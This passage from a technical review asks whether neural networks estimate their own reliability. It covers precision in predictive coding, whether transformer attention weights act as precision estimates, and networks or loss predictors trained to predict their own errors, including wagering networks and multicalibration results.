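In the food example, the hidden layer has the same precision for every piece of food. But some of a layer's predictions are more reliable than others. For example, a cucumber's colour is easier to predict than its size. Granier, Petrovici and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence and second-order errors in cortical circuits*, propose a model of the cortex in which each area predicts both the activity of the area below and the precision of that prediction, which they call "confidence". The higher area computes the prediction and its confidence from its current activity, through separate sets of weights, so confidence can change as soon as the activity does.

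Each area then has two kinds of error. The first is the usual prediction error ε. The second compares the error that the network expected with the one that occurred:

second-order error = ½ × (1/π − ε²)

The confidence error is positive when the prediction was better than expected and negative when it was worse. It averages zero if the confidence is right. The network uses this error to adjust the weights that compute confidence, and passes it up to the higher area, where it changes the activity.

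An earlier version of the work, *Precision estimation and second-order errors in cortical circuits* (2023), simulated two areas of 100 neurons each. Each of several contexts had its own pattern of activity in the higher area and its own means and variances in the lower one. The network learned the correct precisions for each context.

A second simulation tested what second-order errors add. The network had to sort points into two classes with the same centre but different spreads. Suppose both classes are centred on zero, with variances of 1 and 9, and the network receives a value of 3. The prediction error is 3 for either class, so it can't distinguish them. The second-order error is (1 − 9)/2, or −4, for the narrow class and (9 − 9)/2, or 0, for the wide one, because the value is about as far from the centre as expected for the wide class. A network without hidden layers could solve such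 tasks with second-order errors but not with ordinary predictive coding.

A second-order error seems to pass Shea's test for a higher-order representation more clearly than a variance output does. Whether it is correct depends on the confidence the network assigned, and it indicates whether that confidence was too high or too low. But in the classification task, the network uses the error as evidence about the world, to decide which class a point came from. The spreads it learned there are also properties of the data. Granier and colleagues distinguish confidence as they define it from the feeling of being confident, although they think the feeling might emerge from representations of this sort.

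### Whether the network uses precision as a sign of reliability

Learned precision is a state of the running network, so an analyst doesn't need to compare several runs to obtain it. In Bogacz's version, the variance is the strength of a connection through which an error unit inhibits itself, and the unit outputs the error divided by that variance. In the model from Granier and colleagues, the network recomputes confidence from its current activity.

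Precision can also pass the most demanding test of use, which is whether changing it alters the network's estimate when the signal stays the same. In the food example, lowering the receptor's precision from 1 to 0.25 moves the estimated size from 2.5 to 2.8, although the reading is still 2. The network relies less on the reading because of a number that training fitted to past errors.

Whether precision affects a network's answer depends on which way the predictions run. Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks*, prove that if the input is fixed and the output is free, the activities settle at the values an ordinary network would compute in one pass, and every error is zero. Their proof assumes precisions of one, but multiplying a zero error by any other precision still gives zero. In a classifier whose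 layers predict from the image towards the label, precision therefore affects learning but has no further influence when the trained network labels a new image. The network from Baskakovs and colleagues is of this type, and its formula for predicted means contains no precision. In the classifier from Granier and colleagues, the classes predict the data, so precision helps determine the answer.

It is harder to show that precision tracks the network's own reliability. If someone alters a trained network so that all its predictions of the data are two units too high, a precision stored in the connections stays the same until further learning changes it. With value coupling alone, the larger errors can then lower it only through changes in the weights. Volatility coupling would lower it within a few examples, provided the network received the correct values, but noisier data with the same average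 squared error would lower it just as much. Of the predictive coding networks described here, only the one from Tschantz and colleagues has a separate quantity for what it hasn't learned, and that quantity describes the weights rather than the accuracy of a particular answer.

In most of these networks, precision is also separate from the state it describes, since the same activity can occur with high or low precision. Granier and colleagues' model is closer to the reflexive arrangement. The activity of one area determines both a prediction and an estimate of how far that prediction will miss, so a single state has both contents. But the estimate concerns the prediction, not whether the area's own activity is correct. An area that represents a cucumber can predict green with high confidence even when the object is a courgette.

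## Whether attention weights are precision estimates

In a predictive coding network, precision controls how much influence each error has. Some theorists believe that human attention is the same process. *The Many Faces of Attention* (Ransom and Fazelpour, 2020) credits the idea to Friston, who proposed it in 2009 and developed it with Harriet Feldman in 2010. In this theory, a brain attends to something by expecting the prediction errors from it to be reliable and amplifying them. For example, viewers detect an object on a screen faster when an arrow shows them where it will probably appear. The proposed explanation is that they have learned to expect reliable signals from that place, so errors from there get more weight.

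Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also have a mechanism called attention that multiplies signals by weights. If these weights were precision estimates, almost every language model would already be estimating the reliability of its own internal signals.

### How attention weights work

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It keeps a running vector for each token position, called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds its output to that vector. An attention layer computes three further vectors from each running vector: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it compares that position's query q with the key k of each token it can attend to, then averages the values v:

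weight of token j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / sum over all tokens of exp(q · k / √d)

output = sum over all tokens of weight × v

The dot product q · k is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, keeps the scores from growing with d. The rest of the first formula is the *softmax* function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. If two tokens have scores of 1.39 and 0, the exponentials are about 4 and 1, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If their values are 10 and 20, the output is 12.

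Two thermometers with precisions of 4 and 1 read 10 and 20 degrees. The best combined estimate weights each reading by its share of the total precision, again 0.8 and 0.2, which gives the same result, 12. Since the arithmetic is the same, the analogy depends on whether attention weights track reliability.

### The case for the analogy

Singh and Buckley, in *Attention as Implicit Structural Inference*, treat the tokens as points in a graph with unknown connections. Before the comparison, the current position is equally likely to be connected to any token, and the scores say how well each possible connection fits. The softmax then does the same calculation as Bayes' rule:

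p(connection | tokens) = softmax(ln p(tokens, connection))

A weight of 0.8 on a token is an 80 per cent probability that the current position depends on it, and the output is the average of the tokens' values, weighted by these probabilities.

Singh and Buckley also apply the idea to a predictive coding network that has to infer which unit in one layer predicts a given unit in the next. The network multiplies each error by a softmax of the negative squared errors. For errors of 0.5 and 1.5, these factors are about 0.88 and 0.12. Singh and Buckley argue that the factors are functionally equivalent to precision, since they also strengthen some errors and weaken others. However, their equation still contains a separate precision for each unit. A learned precision reflects the average error over many inputs, whereas the softmax factor changes with the current error. The softmax factor gives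 the probability that a connection exists, and a connection can exist between two very noisy signals.

Racioppo (2026), in *Robust Filter Attention*, builds reliability into the weights directly. The method treats each token as a noisy measurement of a hidden state that changes over the course of the text. To estimate the current state, it carries each earlier measurement forward to the present and calculates how uncertain it has become. For a token Δ positions back:

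variance = α × exp(−2μΔ) + β

Each *head* (a part of the layer that computes its own set of weights) learns noise levels that determine its α and β. The rate at which old information decays is μ. When α is negative, variance grows with distance and the head favours recent tokens. When α is positive, more distant tokens are more reliable, because the noise in the original measurement fades as the method carries it forward.

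Higher precision increases the weight of every token at that distance, but it also makes a mismatch between key and query reduce the weight more. In a one-dimensional example with typical settings, a token with a precision of 4 gets four times the weight of a token with a precision of 1 if both match the query exactly, but only 0.64 times the weight if both miss by 1.

Racioppo trained small language models on passages of 512 tokens and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. At that length, the version of the new model that did best on short passages scored 27.54, and a standard transformer with rotary position encoding scored 27.93. At 4,096 tokens, they scored 37.19 and 202.36. Removing the distance-dependent precision raised the new model's scores to 27.69 and 62.83, so this precision helped mainly on passages longer than those in training. But ALiBi,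 an older method that penalizes distance without any explicit model of noise, scored 26.30 at 4,096 tokens.

The precision in this method depends only on the head and the distance, so two tokens at the same distance always have the same precision. The token-specific part of the weight comes from the token's mismatch with the query. Racioppo interprets this as reliability too, since a measurement that disagrees with the current state is probably a bad one. This makes sense for thermometers in one room, but words in a sentence usually don't measure the same thing. In "The capital of France, which I visited in May, is", the word "May" does little to help predict the next word, but it isn't unreliable.

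### The case against the analogy

A standard attention weight measures how relevant a token is to a query. The same token can have a weight of 0.9 for one query and 0.01 for another, even though its value vector is no noisier in the second case. Relevance and reliability can also conflict, as when the only sentence that answers a question is dubious.

A standard attention layer also discards information about reliability that it could have used. If it gives two tokens equal weight, it outputs 15 whether their values are 15 and 15 or 0 and 30, so later layers receive the same average even though the tokens disagree in the second case. *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise* (Long, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares attention with statistical methods that also estimate a quantity from its neighbours but give a variance with each estimate.

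Sometimes a high weight even lets a layer ignore its input. Language models often give a lot of attention to uninformative tokens at the start of a text, which researchers call attention sinks. Long and colleagues explain that a layer adds its output to a running vector, so the output should be close to zero when that vector needs no change. The attention weights have to sum to one, but a head can still keep its output small by putting most of its weight on a token whose value vector is almost zero. Suppose the sink's value vector has a length of 0.01, the average of the other values has a length of at least 1, and the running vector must change by less than 0.09. They prove that the sink's weight must then be at least 0.9. It would be strange to read this weight as an estimate that the token is highly reliable.

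The analogy also assumes that the precision theory is right about people, which Ransom and Fazelpour dispute. They give the example of a hiker who hears a rustle in the bushes. The rustle is probably the wind, so the hiker should expect the signal to be noise, but should pay attention anyway because it might be a cougar. The hiker's attention depends on what is at stake as well as on how reliable the signal is.

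People can also choose to attend to almost anything, such as a bare wall. Attending to the wall makes signals from it more precise, but attending to any other object would do the same for that object. An expectation of precision therefore can't explain why the person chose the wall. The philosopher Andy Clark replies that predictive processing treats desires as a kind of belief that action makes true, so whatever produces the desire to look at the wall would also produce the expectation of precision. Ransom and Fazelpour answer that people can shift attention without moving their eyes, which leaves no bodily prediction error for an action to correct. They add that being able to restate any explanation in terms of precision doesn't show that precision explains anything new.

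*Three Problems for the Predictive Coding Theory of Attention* raises a further problem about searching for an object, such as lost keys. If the brain predicts keys everywhere and amplifies the errors, the largest errors come from everything that isn't the keys. Clark suggests that the brain amplifies signals for the target's features, which allows a provisional detection that then guides the eyes. The paper replies that the theory still has to explain this first detection. Transformer attention handles this case easily, because a query can represent the target's features and be matched against every position at once. It therefore resembles human attention most closely in a case that the precision theory has difficulty explaining.

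Ransom and Fazelpour also argue that precision weighting happens without attention. People who watch someone mouth "ga" while a recording plays "ba" often hear "da". The predictive processing explanation is that the brain gives the sound less weight than usual, but the voice doesn't seem any quieter. This argument is weaker than the one about the hiker, since attending less to a sound needn't make it seem quieter.

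### A transformer with precision added

Long and colleagues give a transformer explicit precisions in a design they call the Bayesian Filtering Transformer. It borrows from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. If the current estimate m has precision λ and a new measurement y has precision λₒ, the *Kalman update* is:

gain = λₒ / (λ + λₒ)

new estimate = m + gain × (y − m)

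new precision = λ + λₒ

For example, if a room's estimated temperature is 20 degrees with a precision of 1, and a thermometer with a precision of 3 reads 24, the gain is 0.75. The new estimate is 23, with a precision of 4.

In the new transformer, the running vector is the current estimate and the attention output is the new evidence. Every position has a second vector that holds a precision for each entry of the first. The layer multiplies each token's ordinary attention weight by its average precision, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This is equivalent to adding the logarithm of the precision to the token's score before the softmax:

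λ × exp(score) = exp(score + ln λ)

Suppose the two tokens with ordinary weights of 0.8 and 0.2 have precisions of 1 and 8. Multiplying each weight by its precision gives 0.8 and 1.6, so the final weights are one third and two thirds. The less relevant token now has more influence because it is more reliable.

The layer also estimates the precision of its output from how much the values disagree:

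variance of output = (weighted average of (v − output)² + 1/d) / (n + 1)

Here n is the effective number of tokens in the average, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. The term 1/d keeps the variance above zero. With weights of one third and two thirds, n is 1.8. If the values are 1 and 4, the output is 3 and, with d at 32, its precision is about 1.4. If the running vector has a precision of 1, the gain is 0.58. Values of 2.9 and 3.05 also give an output of 3, but with a precision of about 77 and a gain of 0.99. The layer therefore adds less of its output when the values disagree, whereas a standard layer discards that disagreement.

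Unlike a true Kalman filter, the design multiplies the gain by the whole attention output, rather than by the difference between that output and the current estimate. Next in the layer, a small feed-forward network changes the vector and its precision together. If it doubles an entry, that entry's variance quadruples, so its precision falls to a quarter. A learned noise term also keeps precision from building up over many layers and driving the gain close to zero.

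Long and colleagues describe the standard transformer as the special case in which every precision is one. This is true of the attention weights, because equal precisions across tokens cancel out. But if the running vector and the attention output both had a precision of one, the gain would be 0.5. A standard transformer adds the full output, which is a gain of 1, and that value can be approached only if the output is far more precise than the running vector.

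They also checked whether a trained network tracks this kind of reliability without being designed to. They used a language model from Qiu and colleagues, in which learned gates scale the output of each attention head, much as a gain would. When the text grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the precision calculated from the model's own values rose by 28 per cent, but the average gate rose only from 0.277 to 0.304, well within its usual variation. The gates didn't follow this measure as the text got longer, though they might still respond to unreliable tokens in other ways.

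### What precision adds in practice

The main experiments were on recommendation, where a network predicts the next item a person will choose. Long and colleagues added precision to three existing designs and tested them on six datasets, with 20 training runs for each combination. They measured how often the correct item was among the network's top ten. The relative change in this measure ranged from a 0.4 per cent loss, which could have been due to chance, to a 15.1 per cent gain. On a dataset of sports products, one design improved by 14.5 per cent for the rarest fifth of items and by 0.4 per cent for the most popular fifth. This is consistent with precision helping most when the network has little information.

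The results for language models fit that pattern less well. The researchers fine-tuned TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to answer questions. In one test they replaced some of the words in the training answers, and in the other they mixed the passage containing the answer with irrelevant ones. The scores measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

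| Training condition | Standard | With precision | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer words replaced | 0.331 | 0.359 | +8.3% |
| 10% replaced | 0.290 | 0.288 | −0.7% |
| 20% replaced | 0.293 | 0.300 | +2.1% |
| 40% replaced | 0.284 | 0.299 | +5.1% |
| 5 passages | 0.232 | 0.256 | +10.3% |
| 10 passages | 0.151 | 0.162 | +7.5% |
| 20 passages | 0.072 | 0.075 | +4.5% |

With all noise levels pooled, precision improved the scores by 3.9 per cent in the first test and 7.8 per cent in the second, and both results are unlikely to be due to chance. But the gains in both tests were largest where there was least noise. Long and colleagues suggest this is because even correct answers contain words that are harder to predict than others. Alternatively, the extra machinery may help for reasons unrelated to detecting unreliable tokens.

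Shaj, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Linear Attention*, explicitly adopt Feldman and Friston's view of attention. Instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, their layer keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with a Kalman filter. Each token supplies a value and a precision for that value. If the summary has precision λ, its precision after the next token is:

new precision = λ / (a² + pλ) + k² × token precision

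The constant a sets how quickly the summary fades, p is the variance it gains between tokens, and k relates the summary to the token's value. Suppose the old precision λ is 4, a and k are 1, and p is 0.25. The precision falls to 2 before the token arrives. A token with a precision of 2 then moves the summary halfway to the token's value, and one with a precision of 6 moves it three-quarters of the way.

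A network with one or two of these layers could track the combined effect of a long series of rearrangements of five objects. Standard attention and comparable summary-based designs needed more layers as the series got longer. On a task of copying selected tokens and ignoring others, a single layer scored 90.7 per cent, compared with 80.6 for Mamba, which also keeps a summary. Setting p to zero makes the summary's precision keep growing, so the layer can no longer adapt how much it forgets. This lowered the score by 14.9 points but left simple memorization almost unchanged. The drop shows that adaptable forgetting is useful, but a gate that provides it could help even if its values were not accurate estimates of reliability.

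In language models with 180 million parameters, the new layers averaged 42.8 per cent on eight tests of common sense and language, about the same as a standard transformer's 42.2. Replacing only the standard transformer's last attention layer raised its average to 45.0. Shaj and colleagues don't claim that the precisions are calibrated, and their networks pass the estimates from one block to the next without the precisions.

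### Whether the added precision is about the network

In the Bayesian Filtering Transformer, part of the precision comes from disagreement among the network's own values. The values may disagree because the text is ambiguous or because the network represents it badly, and the formula doesn't distinguish between these causes. As in an ensemble, the values can also agree and still be wrong if they share an error. The formula treats the values as independent measurements. Racioppo makes a similar assumption and warns that it overstates the total precision, more so the longer the text is.

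For recommendation, another part of the precision comes from how often each item appeared in the training data. This is closer to model ignorance, because it concerns how much the network could learn about each item. But the designers supply it, and as a frequency rank rather than a count. If every item appeared twice as often in the training data, the network would probably learn more about all of them, but their ranks would stay the same. The language models have no such input, so they have to learn each token's starting precision during fine-tuning.

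By the second layer, the ranking had reversed, with an average precision of about 16 for rare items and about 10 for popular ones, although the correlation between precision and popularity was weak. Long and colleagues attribute this to the unreliable context around rare items, which adds little precision to them. But adding less precision can't by itself produce a higher total, so something else must contribute, such as the feed-forward step. They conclude that precision helps with rare items mainly by improving what the feed-forward network learns during training. An estimate of the network's own uncertainty should give lower precision to items that were rare in training, but the network gave them higher precision on average.

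The precision in Kalman Linear Attention can't respond directly to the network's mistakes either. Its update formula contains the token's precision but not the difference between the token's value and the summary. A token that contradicts the summary therefore raises the summary's precision as much as an equally precise token that confirms it. The value-coupled network from Baskakovs and colleagues has nearly the same limitation.

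Both designs compute precision inside the running network and use it. In the example with two tokens, changing one precision from 1 to 8 changes the final weights while the relevance scores stay the same. This would show the network treating a signal as more reliable if the number measured reliability, but calling it precision doesn't establish that. Adding ln λ to a token's score makes every query attend to it more, so training could produce high values of λ for tokens that are generally important. A standard transformer could learn a similar adjustment through its keys, without anyone calling it precision. To tell reliability from importance, an experimenter could make a token less reliable while keeping it equally relevant, and see whether its precision falls. Long and colleagues corrupted words in the training answers, but they measured the effect on the model's answers rather than on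 the precision of those words.

Standard attention weights strongly affect the network's answer, but they do so by selecting which information it uses. A standard transformer may still estimate its own reliability elsewhere, for instance through neurons that scale the confidence of its final output.

In both new designs, precision is a separate state from the one it describes. The Bayesian Filtering Transformer stores it in a second vector beside the running vector, and the same running vector can occur with high or low precision. This separation fits the higher-order view better than the reflexive one, if the second vector represents reliability at all.

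## Networks trained to predict their own errors

A number called precision may not estimate reliability, but researchers can train a network to estimate reliability directly. They record whether a network's answers are right or wrong, then train a second network, or a second output of the same one, to predict this. Because the training target is the correctness of the network's answers, these predictions are the most literal candidates for estimates about the network itself. Researchers have done the same with language models, but the principles are easier to see in small networks.

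### Networks that bet on their own answers

Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network to complete statements about two families, such as "Maria is the wife of Roberto". Some of its hidden units came to distinguish Italians from English people, although nothing in the input gave anyone's nationality. Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, use this example to explain a distinction they take from Clark and Karmiloff-Smith. The knowledge about nationality is *in* the network but not *for* the network, which can use it only to complete the statements. They suggest that a second network could begin to change this by reading the first one's internal states.

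In their main simulation, the first network learned to recognise the ten digits as they appear on a digital watch. The second network received the activity of the first one's 100 hidden units and had two outputs, a high wager and a low wager. It learned to wager high when the first network was right and low when the first network was wrong. The idea of using wagers came from Persaud and colleagues, who had people bet on their own decisions and assumed that people bet well only when they are aware of what they know.

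The two networks trained together for 200 rounds. Early on, the second network mostly bet low, which was usually the right bet because the first network misidentified most digits. By round 40, the first network was right about half the time, and the second network's wagers were no better than chance. The second network then began to bet high more often, and its wagers improved as the first network became more accurate.

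A network that ignored the hidden units and always made whichever bet succeeded more often would produce much the same curve. If the first network is right 10 per cent of the time, always betting low succeeds 90 per cent of the time, as does always betting high if the first network is right 90 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, either fixed bet succeeds half the time. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that the second network could identify which particular answers were right.

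*Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) used a different design. The first network learned to reproduce its input, and comparator units subtracted each input from the corresponding output. The second network based its wager on the pattern of differences. One simulation added noise to the input to imitate a patient with blindsight. Another trained the first network for a short or a long period on strings of letters that followed an artificial grammar.

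A wager is advantageous if it is high after a right answer or low after a wrong one. The last two columns are calculated from the counts that Pasquali and colleagues published. All figures are percentages.

| Condition | Right answers | Advantageous wagers | Right when wager was high | Right when wager was low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight task, noisy input | 78.5 | 48.5 | 94 | 72 |
| Blindsight task, clear input | 80 | 66 | 92 | 66 |
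| Grammar task, short training | 72 | 56 | 81 | 65 |
| Grammar task, long training | 98 | 65 | 99 | 96 |

With noisy input, the networks answered well but made advantageous wagers only about half the time. Pasquali and colleagues compare this to the patient, who could locate faint stimuli but did not bet well on the answers. But while the noise made the networks wager low more often, the answers they bet high on were still right far more often than the ones they bet low on. The patient's answers to faint stimuli were right 67 per cent of the time with high wagers and 76 per cent with low ones, so those bets had no such connection to accuracy.

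The grammar task tested whether a network trained to monitor another could apply that skill to new material. The second network first learned to bet on how well the first one reproduced random patterns. The researchers then froze the second network, reset the first and trained it on the letter strings. The second network had learned nothing about the grammar, so its bets could depend only on how well the first network's outputs matched its inputs. After short training, 81 per cent of its high bets were right, compared with 65 per cent of its low ones. After long training it did poorly, since a high bet would have been advantageous in 98 per cent of cases.

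A third simulation used a card game in which the correct choice isn't available as an input, so a comparator couldn't check the first network's choice against it. Instead, the second network took the first network's hidden units as input, as in the digit task. Pasquali and colleagues say that this second network doesn't represent accuracy, because its knowledge depends on the same task and the same causal chain as the first network's. By that standard, the digit network from 2007 may not represent accuracy either.

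Cleeremans and colleagues propose that a system has conscious experience if and only if it has learned about its own representations of the world. They add that the system must have learned this by itself over its development and must care about what happens to it, and they say that no artificial system of the time met these conditions. Pasquali and colleagues say that their own networks are obviously not conscious.

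*Learning to be conscious*, by Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, later set a higher standard for what counts as a metarepresentation. Redescription alone isn't enough, because every layer of a network redescribes the layer below. A metarepresentation must also represent the relation between a representation and what it represents. A network that receives only hidden units doesn't clearly do this. The comparator comes closer because it receives both the input and the first network's reproduction of it.

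*MAPS* (Vargas Mazuera, Kastel and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to reinforcement learning with several agents. Its grammar networks train for 3 rounds in the "low consciousness" condition and 12 in the "high consciousness" condition (*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, 2025). The labels therefore refer to the amount of training.

### The loss that an output already implies

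A second network is useful as a monitor only if it predicts errors better than the first network's own output does. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, worked out when this is possible.

Suppose a network gives an X-ray a probability p of showing a fracture. Let y be 1 if there is a fracture and 0 if there isn't, and let the loss be (y − p)². If p is 0.9 and nine in ten such X-rays do show a fracture, the loss is 0.01 for those nine and 0.81 for the tenth, which averages 0.09. A classifier's *self-entropy* is its expected loss, calculated as if its output probabilities were correct. Here it is p(1 − p), which anyone can calculate from the output without training a second network.

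Now suppose that only 60 per cent of the X-rays with an output of 0.9 show a fracture. The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, far above the implied 0.09. A second network trained on past losses could learn to predict 0.33. But someone could also use the same records to correct the first network's output to 0.6. Its expected loss would then fall to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is also the implied loss, so the second network would add nothing.

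This works in general because the loss splits into two parts:

(y − p)² = p(1 − p) + (y − p)(1 − 2p)

The first part of the loss is the self-entropy, and the second is the error in the probability, y − p, multiplied by a number that depends only on the output. A monitor that predicts how far the loss will depart from the self-entropy therefore has to predict whether p is too high or too low, and that prediction can be used to correct p. Gollakota and colleagues prove a version of this for every *proper* loss, meaning one that is lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one.

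### What the monitor is allowed to see

How much a monitor can detect depends on its inputs. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish between loss predictors that receive only the network's output, those that also receive its input, and those that receive both plus a representation of the input. The representation may be internal, such as the activity of the network's last few layers, or external, such as features from another network or a doctor's notes.

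Even when a network is perfectly calibrated, a monitor with more information can predict its losses more accurately than its output does. Imagine 100 X-rays that all receive an output of 0.9. In 25 of them a metal plate partly hides the bone, and 15 of these show a fracture. The other 75 all show one. Since 90 of the 100 have fractures, the output is calibrated, and the average loss is 0.09, as the output implies. A monitor given only the output can't improve on that prediction. A monitor also given the presence or absence of a plate can predict a loss of 0.33 for the first group and 0.01 for the second. But using that same information to change the outputs to 0.6 and 1 would lower the average loss to 0.06 and make the implied losses correct in both groups.

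*Multicalibration* is the stronger property that this network lacks. It requires the probabilities to be right on average within every group that a chosen set of tests can pick out, such as X-rays with a metal plate. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) presents it as a remedy for a weakness of ordinary calibration, which can't by itself distinguish predictors that any reasonable loss function would tell apart. If each test c gives every case a weight between −1 and 1, then:

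multicalibration error = largest size of the average of (y − p) × c, over all tests c

Tests can use the same information as loss predictors, so each kind of loss predictor has a matching kind of calibration. The main theorem connects them through the loss predictor's *advantage*, which is how much lower its mean squared error is than that of the self-entropy when both estimate the loss:

½ × largest advantage ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage)

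The upper limit allows a slightly larger set of loss predictors. For the X-rays, the monitor that sees the plate has an advantage of 0.25 × 0.24² + 0.75 × 0.08², about 0.019. The tests in the theorem are built from the gap between the loss predictor and the self-entropy, so wherever a monitor does better than the self-entropy, it also identifies outputs that someone could fix.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low. It shows that rescaling the confidence scores seldom helps in deciding which answers to accept, because it rarely changes the order of the scores. Replacing 0.9 with 0.8 for all 100 X-rays would leave them tied. A score that took account of the plate would rank the 75 clear ones first, and "fracture" would be right for every one of them.

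### What this means for the three views

A separate self-monitor can add little to a well-trained classifier. Such a monitor could still represent the network's reliability, even if its estimate is redundant. But the redundancy weakens one reason to expect training to produce higher-order states in classifiers, which is that they would predict errors the main output misses.

The result fits the world-directed view well. Self-entropy is calculated by assuming that fractures occur at the rate the network gives, so it follows from a claim about X-rays and doesn't reflect any doubt about that claim. A single output does determine both the answer and the expected error, as a self-representing state would, and a supporter of the reflexive view could cite this. But it doesn't show that the output is about the network, since the date on a letter also determines the letter's age, and the letter needn't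 be about its age. Even when self-entropy is accurate, it can't separate noise from ignorance any better than the probability it is calculated from.

Fleming and Daw argue that a system needs a second internal variable to detect its own errors. This is consistent with the theorem, because the confidence variable in their model has partly independent noise and so carries evidence that the decision didn't use. The theorem allows a monitor with such evidence to help, but it also implies that the same evidence could have improved the decision. This is roughly what happens when people notice a mistake and correct it.

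### Where a separate monitor still helps

Many real classifiers are not well trained, and a monitor can predict their errors until someone corrects the classifiers. Gollakota and colleagues showed this with two standard datasets, one about credit defaults and the other about a bank's marketing calls. They trained six kinds of classifier and four kinds of loss predictor, then measured calibration within 13 subgroups of people in the first dataset and 15 in the second.

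The worse a classifier's calibration in its worst subgroup, the larger the loss predictors' advantage over it. With decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes (a simple method that treats the input features as independent), the advantage was greater in the subgroups where calibration was worse. With logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, it was negligible even within subgroups. These results agree with the theory. The theorem also covers monitors that use a network's hidden layers, which are closer to self-monitoring, but the experiments tested only loss predictors that were given the input and output.

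A monitor may also have information that the network lacked. A hospital using an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere might give its monitor each patient's medical history, which could reveal errors even if the classifier had made the best possible use of the X-rays. A monitor with much less computing power than the network may benefit from reading the network's hidden layers, while a powerful one could recompute those layers from the input.

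Some tasks have no self-entropy to compare the predicted error with. The image model Segment Anything marks which pixels belong to an object, and a separate output predicts how well the marked region overlaps the correct one. Gollakota and colleagues note that such a model doesn't necessarily come with an implied error. The same is true of a weather network that outputs only "20 degrees", but adding a variance output gives it an estimate of its error.

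Self-entropy can also be an accurate estimate of loss when the network is poorly calibrated. If a network outputs 0.5 for every X-ray, its squared loss is always 0.25, as its output implies, even if every X-ray shows a fracture.

A second output may be useful during training even if it ends up redundant. Gollakota and colleagues compare it to the detector in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces fakes and another tries to spot them. The first network improves by learning from the detector's successes, and by the end of training the detector should ideally be unable to tell the fakes from real examples.

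### Removing a self-model

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (Phua, December 2025) reports the effect of removing a monitor from a trained agent. The agent moved around a simple grid, saw a noisy cue of one of two types, and went to one of two zones to indicate which type it was. On half the trials it also gave a confidence rating between 0 and 1. A rating above 0.5 counted as a bet, which gained a point if the answer was right and lost one if it was wrong.

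The agent kept information about the cue in a small memory called the workspace. A separate module, the self-model, received a summary of the workspace, the agent's recurrent state, its scores for the possible actions and two measures of uncertainty. It turned these 89 numbers into a vector that varied in only about two independent ways. The confidence output depended only on this vector, while the part that chose actions read the workspace directly. Phua trained the agent to copy the actions of a program that had access to the right answers, and trained the confidence output on whether the agent's intended answer was right.

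Phua then replaced the self-model's vector with zeros and changed nothing else. Over 20 separately trained agents, average accuracy went from 88.5 to 88.2 per cent, but the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.92 to 0.50, the same as guessing. Without the self-model, the agents gave nearly the same confidence, about 0.54, on every trial. Phua compares this to blindsight and considers it consistent with higher-order theories of consciousness, but says that the agents are not conscious.

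Most of this result followed from how the network was wired. Actions didn't depend on the self-model, so removing it could hardly affect them. The confidence output received input only from the self-model, so without it confidence had to become almost constant, and constant confidence always scores 0.50. Pasquali and colleagues had avoided this kind of test in 2010 by adding noise instead of cutting the connections between their two networks, because cutting them "would obviously result in a dissociation".

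Phua also calls the result a double dissociation, but that normally requires a second kind of damage with the opposite effect, where performance collapses but confidence stays accurate. When Phua disabled the workspace and left the self-model intact, confidence fell to chance as well, with a score of 0.492.

In control experiments, replacing the self-model's vector with noise or shuffling it also reduced the score to about 0.50, so the agent needed the vector's content and not just an active connection. A standard statistical summary with the same effective number of dimensions predicted correctness only about 5 per cent less well than the self-model. The self-model's inputs already included action scores and measures of uncertainty, so it may largely have passed on confidence that was present elsewhere in the agent. An experimenter could test this by comparing the self-model with the confidence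 implied by the action scores alone, the baseline that Gollakota and colleagues recommend.

In another experiment, Phua added noise to the workspace. An agent without a self-model fell to 75 per cent accuracy when the noise was about 4 per cent as large as the signal. Agents trained with a self-model stayed above 80 per cent even when the noise was half as large as the signal. But they were just as robust when Phua switched the self-model off and let the action output read the workspace directly. Their robustness must therefore have come from something else in their design or training, perhaps partly from how training the confidence output changed the layers it shared with the rest of the agent.

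### Whether the estimates are about the network

A wager that an answer is right seems to pass Shea's test for a higher-order representation, because whether the wager is correct depends on the content of the answer. If the first network changed its answer from "3" to "8" for the same image, the correct wager could change too. But the wager, like a variance output, combines uncertainty from noise with uncertainty from ignorance.

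The designs also differ in whether they monitor the answer the network actually gives. If someone rewired the digit network's output so that every "3" became an "8", its hidden units would not change, and the second network would keep betting high on answers that were now wrong. A comparator would detect the fault because it checks the actual output against the input. This works only when the input already contains the correct output, and noise that the first network fails to reproduce would also increase the mismatch.

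In the wagering networks and Phua's agent, the estimate is a state of the running system. The loss predictors that Gollakota and colleagues tested were separate programs trained afterwards, although the theorem also covers a second output inside the same network. Self-entropy can be calculated from the classifier's output, but nothing in the classifier needs to compute it.

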